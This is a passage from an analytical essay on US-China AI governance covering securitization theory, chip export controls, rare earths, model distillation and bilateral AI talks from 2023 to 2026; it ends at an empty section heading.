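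Zeng gives two reasons why the security framing of AI spread so easily. The first is a long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology. Chinese schoolchildren learn that their country fell behind the industrial powers in the nineteenth century and suffered a "century of humiliation" as a result, so a warning about falling behind in AI needs little explanation. The State Council drew on the same worry in 2017 when it listed what China lacked, including core algorithms and high-end chips. The second is regime security, the Party's need to stay in power, which gives it an interest both in tools for monitoring society and in preventing AI from destabilizing it. Tension with the United States strengthened both concerns.

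Zeng also predicted that this would backfire. Security language persuades people at home, but it could make AI policy inward-looking and nationalistic, which would harm the industry and China's hopes of leading it. Foreign governments would respond in kind, and investors and talented researchers would stay away.

Beijing's securitizing move led to an investment boom, but the weakest part of the case is whether the audience accepted the security claim. Officials in cities that wrote AI plans may have believed that national security was at stake, or may simply have wanted growth and the promotions that come with it. Bartley cites research by Khanal and colleagues which found that local governments pursued AI's economic potential at the expense of the central government's security and defence priorities. This suggests that they took the money and ignored the security argument. The measures were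 also hardly exceptional, since governments everywhere offer tax breaks.

Zeng said in the interview that China wanted to be an AI superpower for "primarily economic" reasons. This is compatible with the article, because the Party's claim to rule rests heavily on rising living standards, so a slow economy is a security problem for the Party. This makes trade and security harder to separate in China than in the United States.

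### From anxiety to confidence

The mobilization that Zeng described was loosely organized, and the central government has since tightened control. Bartley dates the change to about 2022, when planners concluded that local efforts were not meeting national goals and that American export controls were cutting off the foreign chips those efforts had relied on. China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025 but was making an estimated 30% in 2024. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized local governments for "reckless investment" in AI and other favored industries. Bartley concludes that the Party now directly controls technologies it considers vital, such as chips and AI, and allows more freedom elsewhere.

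After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the Chinese government also began to worry about what chatbots might say. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the release alarmed Beijing both as a sign that China was losing the technological competition and as a threat to the Party's ideology. The government responded by regulating generative AI while also promoting it. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and their providers to register with the authorities. Security concerns thus led to more government power over AI in China, while American politicians soon began citing such concerns to argue that their own government should have less.

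Chinese anxiety about falling behind has eased. In an article for *International Affairs*, Zeng (2025) reported that Chinese strategists still admired American leadership in AI and talked of catching up rather than overtaking. But in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a "newly found confidence" among China's leaders afterwards. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure. Zeng thinks the insecurity shifted from Beijing to Washington. By July 2026 a commentator in the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, was writing that "The United States' panic makes sense" (Asia Times, 2026).

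Zeng's prediction of harm to the industry has not obviously come true so far. Xinhua counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, which would be surprising if the industry had turned inward. Zeng's prediction that foreign governments would respond in kind has held up much better.

As the government grew more confident, it adopted "AI Plus", a policy that is mostly about growth and aims to get factories, hospitals, farms and offices to adopt AI quickly. *Structural consistency in AI governance* traces the policy to the premier's 2025 report to the legislature, which tied it to productivity and modernization. That August, the State Council set a goal for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, explained the thinking in June 2026. Asia Times quotes him as saying that China's advantage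 "was never about building the largest model" but lay in having more factories and more uses. An official who thinks this way has less reason to see AI as a race with one winner.

Self-reliance is still a theme, however. In 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. An American agency might well have treated a Chinese model the same way.

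### "Common wealth" and "small circles"

Since 2023, Chinese leaders' international proposals on AI have combined requests for safety with complaints about American policy. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States widened its chip controls. He asked governments to keep AI under human control and to give equal weight to development and security. He also said that every country, whatever its political system, has an equal right to develop AI, and he opposed exclusive groups and barriers that would deny that right.

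In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance", Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its 13 points combine safety standards with shared infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a new international organization.

A year later, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding that organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories, none of them Western. According to the agreement, WAICO should ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a "natural development"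 of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

Xi promised mostly development aid at the launch. China will offer 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, open cooperation centers with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These measures are useful and give poorer countries a reason to join, but they would do little to stop a dangerous model from leaving a laboratory.

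Xi's speech that day also contained the clearest official statement on security. According to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), one of his four points called on countries both to keep AI "always under human control" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xi asked the world to take the technology's dangers seriously and to stop treating it as a weapon in a national rivalry. In securitization theory, the second request is a call for desecuritization.

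Other officials repeated the message through the autumn. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to govern AI well together, so that it would "safeguard common security", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI* (2026). At an internet conference in Wuzhen in November, Li promised to respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns but opposed a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, 2026).

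On November 16 a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had signed, and whether it would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed and exclusive small circles. About the meeting, Mao said only that the two sides were in contact. The answer was mild and did not link the declaration to the summit. China had founded a group of its own four months earlier, which an American diplomat could have pointed out in reply.

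Vuori sorts China's statements on global problems into three groups. Roughly, a government can make an issue a political concern for the whole world (macropoliticization), present it as a threat to the world's survival (macrosecuritization), or argue that others should stop presenting it that way (macrodesecuritization). Phrases such as "common wealth" mostly fall short of macrosecuritization, although they sound similar. Mao's answer describes humanity as owning something valuable rather than as potentially threatened by something dangerous, so it is macropoliticization. Xi's warning about overstretched security is macrodesecuritization. Only the phrase about human control comes close to macrosecuritization, and Chinese leaders seldom say what would happen if humans lost that control. Similarly, Vuori found that they never argued that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity.

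### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. In its 2017 plan, the State Council used the word both for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI and for national security. The phrase that Xinhua translates as "secure and controllable" in Xi's 2026 speech almost certainly contains the same word, and Chinese regulators have used that phrase for rules that favored domestic suppliers of computers and software. So when a Chinese official proposes cooperation on AI *anquan*, an American could interpret this as an offer to prevent accidents, a wish to control what chatbots say about the Party, or a preference for Chinese chips, though the official may not see these as separate subjects.

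Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences among the United States, the European Union and China. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and Xi's 2023 initiative. A program moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored how strongly any two terms, *x* and *y*, attract each other:

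score = log₂[ P(x,y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each term appears in 10% of the windows, both would appear in 1% by chance. If both appear in 4%, the score is 2 ÷ 4.64, or about 0.43.

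In the EU's texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was closest to "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbors, which they take to show where each government applies its power. These were certification procedures in the EU, sectors such as education, employment and finance in the United States, and the labelling of generated content in China.

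Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU certifies a product, the United States improves the performance of a system, and China keeps a service from disturbing social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct joint rules even if everyone sincerely wanted them.

The European result is solid, because "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result is much weaker than it looks, because the scores for "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to rest on a single mention. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and each of these words appears in exactly 15. In the Chinese result, "stability" appears in 135 windows, which suggests about nine mentions, nearly all of them close to *anquan*. This is better evidence than the American result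 has, but still not much to support a theory of the Chinese state.

Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a bridge between technical and political terms, though their own figures give little support for this. The usual measure of a bridge is how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, and *anquan* scores 0.051 on it, compared with 0.298 for "R&D" and 0.286 for "algorithm".

The choice of texts matters even more. The nearly fifty terms listed for the United States include neither "China" nor "national security", although American officials used both constantly in these years, so the sample must consist mainly of documents about consumer protection and civil rights. It can show that American and Chinese regulators worry about different harms, but not how the two governments think about each other.

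For the same reason, Guo and Zhang go too far when they argue that the two countries cannot be competing over a single asset because they regulate different objects. Both want the same advanced chips. Governments also don't need a common definition of safety to cooperate on one danger. If both want to keep criminals from using AI to attack hospitals, they can work on that while they disagree about chatbots. Still, the study and the double meaning of *anquan* together show that a joint statement on "AI safety" may commit the two sides to less than its English readers suppose.

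### Sincere or strategic?

People who study this record disagree about how far to believe it. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, takes Beijing's concern about AI's dangers as genuine. Xiao's evidence, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), is that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech to safety and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is risk-based language that names no enemy. Xiao had warned in May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), that "excessive securitisation of technology" deepens mistrust, so the vocabulary of the Copenhagen School has become part of the argument between the two countries. Xiao works at a leading Chinese university and is unlikely to call the government insincere, but does criticize it for not announcing a clear agenda for its talks with Washington.

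Skeptics think that Beijing talks about humanity to gain influence. *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, connects China's AI diplomacy to its older campaign for "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may control the internet within its borders. The foundation believes that China now lobbies for "AI sovereignty" in the same way, while exporting AI to other authoritarian governments and pursuing self-reliance at home. According to Xiao, some people in American policy circles see WAICO as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Vuori's theory gives some support to the skeptics, because it treats a state that speaks for humanity as bidding for the position of a major power. The test of that bid is whether other states feel compelled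 to respond.

Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of American motives. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the 2026 talks that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected Washington to use the talks to write global rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations. The fear is understandable, since American officials have justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds. It does not mean that safety proposals are a trick, and state media have their own reasons to spread it.

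Conduct inside China is better evidence of which reading is right than speeches, because an insincere government would give the same speeches. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026 than in June 2025. Regulators, who had mostly been concerned with the content AI systems produce, are now also concerned with the systems' capabilities. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results with a model in the past year. The government can make every chatbot provider register, so it could presumably make them all publish test results too, but it has not yet done so.

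Thorbecke thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously and needs persuading that safety is not a pretext for holding China back. This view is probably closer to the truth than either extreme, since a government can fear an accident and still want to write the rules. It also implies that Beijing has a condition much like Trump's, since Beijing seems willing to discuss guardrails if they do not keep China behind the United States. Both governments could accept an agreement to report accidents to each other. A limit on computing power would be much harder to agree on, because the country with fewer chips would suspect that the limit was meant to preserve the gap.

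## Chip export controls: a security measure that became a trade issue

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States partly because Washington has restricted their sale since 2022. These export controls follow more directly from the national-security framing than anything else the US government has done on AI, so they are a good test of how firmly it holds that framing. Since 2025, the government has let China buy some of the restricted chips in return for a share of the sales revenue.

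### What the controls restrict

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms. A government with power over some of these steps can slow AI development in a country that has no substitutes.

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, began to use its licensing power against China. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers now needed a license to send China the most advanced computing chips or equipment for a supercomputer. BIS also restricted the machines and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make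 such chips themselves. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the restrictions applied to manufacturing processes of 14 or 16 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean newer technology). If a Chinese company owned the factory, BIS would deny license applications by default. Some of the rules also cover chips that foreign firms such as TSMC make with American technology.

BIS said that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One of its officials added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", using a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan as an argument for controls.

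Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a few technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said the controls rested on "straightforward national security concerns". The following April, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he rejected China's charge of a "technology blockade" and promised to restrict only technology that could "tilt the military balance".

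Sullivan had set a broader aim three weeks before the controls appeared. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Controls on military use need only keep the chips from the army, while a policy of maximizing the lead has no natural limit and also holds back civilian companies. *Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the controls were in effect meant to slow China's progress dramatically or even freeze it.

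Sullivan's words therefore support both the American and the Chinese descriptions of the controls. The distinction is also hard to draw in practice, because the same chip can be used to train a chatbot or a targeting system. CSIS called the controls the most expansive in decades, so in this case the government did take the exceptional measures that securitization theorists look for.

### The yard grows

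BIS widened the controls almost every year. In October 2023 it added more kinds of chipmaking machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also extended the licence requirement for these machines to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. From November 2023, sellers of advanced chips also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if its data center was elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS restated this rule in May 2026 because companies had come to doubt that it still applied.

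In the last days of Biden's presidency, BIS tried to require licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving it to countries that accepted safety and security conditions. This justification is broader than the one in the 2022 announcement and closer to risk-based language, though the rule still excluded China. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump's officials said they would not enforce the rule.

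### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 would need a licence because China might use it in a supercomputer, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion loss. The government reversed its decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks about magnets from China, and argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, and said he had first asked for 20%.

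The arrangement had an obvious legal problem, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. In December 2025, Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip, and that the government would take 25%. This time his officials used a different method. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and the United States raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). BIS also required the chips to be tested in a US laboratory before export. Chips from Taiwan therefore have to enter the country first, and the government can collect its share as an import tariff instead of an export tax.

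The terms in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) combine military and commercial concerns. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen its own customers. The seller must show that the sale will not delay any American order, and it may ship China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States. These two conditions on the seller protect American buyers and keep China behind in total computing power, whoever uses the chips.

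BIS called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It also exempted the rule from a presidential order on cutting regulation because, it said, the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. The government thus gave the same reason for easing the controls in 2026 as for imposing them in 2022, but its theory of how chips affect security had changed. As Werbach observed, officials who want the whole world to use American chips can regard a sale as a way to win.

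### China hesitates to buy

The Chinese government responded to the offer of chips with its own security warnings. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia said it did not. The regulator published no evidence, but American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which gave Beijing a reason to worry, or at least a pretext.

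Beijing was equally cautious about the H200. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials delayed purchases while they debated whether buying would deepen China's dependence on the United States, which was Lutnick's reason for selling. China's AI companies wanted the chips because they had no real domestic substitute for some work. Lee suggested watching the shipments to see whether China's "security hawks or development boosters" were winning.

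American officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August, China admitted the first H200s under its own import licences, but buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

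Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

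### Rare earths

China also built its own export controls. It supplies roughly 70% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, cars and weapons. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much wider rules that covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Officials would review exports case by case if the buyer wanted to make logic chips at 14 nanometers or below. That limit was almost the same as the one BIS had set in 2022, which suggests that China had studied the American controls closely.

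Later that month Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the October rules until November 2026. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says that each side pledged not to take steps the other would see as a major escalation. The truce covered measures that both governments had justified on security grounds. They agreed to it after each had shown that it could stop the other's factories, and neither had to stop describing the other as a threat.

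### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in a Malaysian data center and sending its programs there over the internet. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to stop this. BIS filed it on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out the terms. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule measures computing power by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the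 numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit allows ordinary business software but not serious competition. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling, but exempted American companies. At the same time, it formally withdrew most of Biden's worldwide licensing rule.

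BIS (2026) wrote that the United States wanted the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" but would not let others exploit it in ways that threatened national security. It also said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom disclose that someone else wrote their rules, and BIS may have wanted to distance itself from this one because The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* had reported that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

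China answered within a day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries described chips as ordinary trade when criticizing the American rule, but the Commerce Ministry invoked security when threatening a response.

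### Where trade bargaining stops

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade, a standing forum for trade disputes. The White House called it and a parallel Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the summit. But the Board of Trade seems to deal only with "non-sensitive goods", which Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, takes to include farm products, energy and consumer goods but not advanced chips, AI or export controls. The status of rare earths is less clear, because the White House listed them among the summit's results but China's main statement did not name them.

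The board first met on November 13 to discuss lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BIS filed the remote-access rule three days later. Trump and Xi still met, agreed to maintain their trade truce and spoke of guardrails for AI, but made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. Each side could evidently take a security measure that the other resented without stopping the talks about soybeans, but progress in those talks also does little to resolve the dispute over chips.

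The limits of trade bargaining therefore depend on who decides what counts as "sensitive". Cory Combs, a supply-chain analyst writing in the DigiChina forum, expects the Treasury Department to have the most influence over that decision for Chinese investment, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will chair the Board of Investment. Combs gives the example of batteries, in which Chinese firms lead. The United States might welcome a Chinese battery factory but refuse the electronics and software that go with it. The Treasury also helped direct the remote-access rule, so one department now has a large part in deciding what the two countries may and may not bargain over.

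### Does selling chips desecuritize them?

The H200, the best test so far, gives little support to many business groups' hope that negotiating over chips as ordinary goods would calm the whole US-China relationship. The US government offered the chips but continued to treat them as a security matter, with licences, tests and volume limits. China then debated whether accepting them would put its own security at risk. The US cannot turn chips back into an ordinary trade issue by itself if China suspects that they are a trap.

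Relations improved after Washington loosened its controls, which is some evidence for the claim. But Washington loosened them in exchange for Chinese restraint on rare earths, so fear of mutual damage explains the improvement at least as well as any new way of talking about chips. The truce fits Wæver's second option, in which states still treat an issue as a threat but choose responses that do not set off a security dilemma. Triolo thinks both governments may have learned that "escalate to de-escalate" does not work, though the remote-access rule suggests that Washington has not fully learned this.

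The opposite worry is that putting a price on chips makes security commitments look negotiable. In April 2025 the US government said that the H20 was too risky to sell without a licence, and four months later the risk was acceptable for 15%. Suppose a Chinese analyst at first thinks it 60% likely that Washington sincerely believes the chips are dangerous. Suppose also that a sincere government would agree to such a sale 20% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time. After the sale, the analyst should put the chance of sincerity at

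(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

These numbers are invented, and a government can also change its mind for good reasons, such as the chip becoming outdated. But the reasoning applies to allies too. Sullivan said in 2023 that key partners had adopted similar restrictions. A Dutch or Japanese government that gave up its companies' sales for security could fairly ask why Nvidia should be allowed to resume sales.

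China's reaction in November 2026 gives this worry some support. The Commerce Ministry treated the new rule as a breach of the presidents' understanding and asked Washington to return to "consultation", as one would expect if Beijing regarded the controls as part of a trade deal. But this evidence is weak, because Beijing also called the 2022 controls illegitimate, when Washington was not offering to trade them away. Feifei Hung, in the same forum, sees a similar problem with Taiwan, where Trump has bargained with American security commitments.

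The United States can negotiate over chip controls without ruining their credibility. Governments have long traded one military restriction for another, and a control that Washington would never lift gives Beijing nothing to bargain for. The controls' credibility depends on what the United States accepts in return for easing them. Easing them in exchange for inspections of how Chinese companies use the chips would reduce the danger that justified the controls, but taking a share of Nvidia's revenue does not.

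### Distillation: theft, competition or a way around the controls?

A developer with few chips can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It needs less computing power to reach a given level because the stronger model's owner has already paid for much of the trial and error. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

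On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

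Chinese companies' copying of American AI models can be treated as a commercial dispute over broken terms of service, which courts could settle with damages or the companies with a licence fee. It can also be treated as a security problem, because it offers a way around the chip controls, and a fee would not fix that. American developers have an interest in making both complaints, because security agencies can act against foreign competitors far more forcefully than a company's lawyers can. One way to tell the complaints apart is to ask whether Washington would object as strongly if a French company did the same thing. If not, the objection is mainly about China. Copying also creates a shared risk that should worry Beijing, because a copied model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

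How much distillation contributes also matters for policy. If the American official is right, chip controls alone cannot preserve the lead, and Washington will want to restrict access to models as well. But if the people close to the Chinese developers are right, such restrictions would slow China only a little, and American companies would lose customers.

### Are the controls worth their cost?

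The strongest argument for the controls is that they deny China something it cannot yet replace. Chinese developers rented chips abroad because they could not get enough at home. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. That would lengthen the American lead and give American developers more time for testing, if they chose to use it. There is also no easy way to allow only civilian use, because a buyer can resell a chip or use it for something else, and American inspectors can visit a Chinese data center only if Beijing lets them.

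Critics answer that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that the controls convinced Chinese officials not to rely on any other power for vital technology. It quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which warned in 2023 of "harming the U.S. semiconductor ecosystem without advancing national security". The association's members lose sales under the controls, so it has a financial interest in opposing them. The State Council had already complained in 2017, well before the controls, about China's lack of high-end chips. The controls therefore probably did less to change officials' minds than those of Chinese companies, which would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia.

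The essay also borrows a test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works if the target needs the trade more than the sender does, cannot buy the goods elsewhere, and could tolerate making the concession. The controls fail this test because China could retaliate with rare earths and would never accept permanent inferiority. But the test is for measures that aim to change a government's behaviour, whereas the controls mainly aim to deny China computing power. For that, the only essential condition is that China cannot buy the chips elsewhere.

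That condition is weakening. James thinks the H200 came too late for Nvidia to win back the Chinese market because domestic chips had already taken it. Moonshot's estimate suggests, however, that domestic chips still can't fully replace Nvidia's for training the largest models. As Chinese chips improve, the controls will deny China less, and Washington will be able to ask for less in return for lifting them.

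## The US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China talked about AI even as they fought over chips. Since November 2023, both governments have put three commitments to each other in writing: to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their other agreements are vaguer or reported by only one side.

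### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In early November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later Biden met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House said afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Chinese officials listed an intergovernmental AI dialogue among the summit's results. The *South China Morning Post* had reported before the meeting that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government announced such a pledge.

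The Biden administration had widened the chip controls a month earlier. So from the beginning the two governments could discuss AI as a shared risk even while the United States treated China's access to the hardware as a security threat.

The two governments held the dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and a Foreign Ministry diplomat, Yang Tao, led the Chinese side. They had come to discuss shared risks, but each side also used the meeting to criticize the other. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) describes an exchange of views on technological risks and global governance but omits these complaints. The two sides issued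 no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States supported. Both resolutions are non-binding, exclude military uses, and treat AI mostly as a means of development. They were easy to agree on because neither country had to give anything up.

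The most specific commitment came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had called for prudence in developing military AI. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, so the Lima statement marked a change in what Beijing would say publicly.

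The Lima commitment is narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still be in control, as Lima requires, but would be acting on information that no human had checked. Neither the United States nor China offered a way to verify the promise, and probably neither had wanted to hand this decision to a machine anyway. Even a promise that requires little of either side can be useful, though, if it gives officials an agreed text to build on.

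### The pause in 2025

The Geneva dialogue did not meet again after Trump returned to office in 2025. In February, China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, but the United States refused to. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October, the Chinese government named AI as a promising area for cooperation, alongside fighting infectious disease and money laundering, but the meeting produced a trade truce and no AI talks.

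Describing AI as a race may have contributed to the pause, but it can't have been enough by itself to prevent talks, because the Trump administration resumed them in 2026 while still using that description. Werbach argues that Trump's officials believed the race would have a winner. If so, they had little reason to discuss safeguards with China. There were also other obstacles. A change of president usually interrupts diplomacy, and the tariff war of 2025 made talks on other subjects difficult until the Busan truce.

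### Beijing and New York

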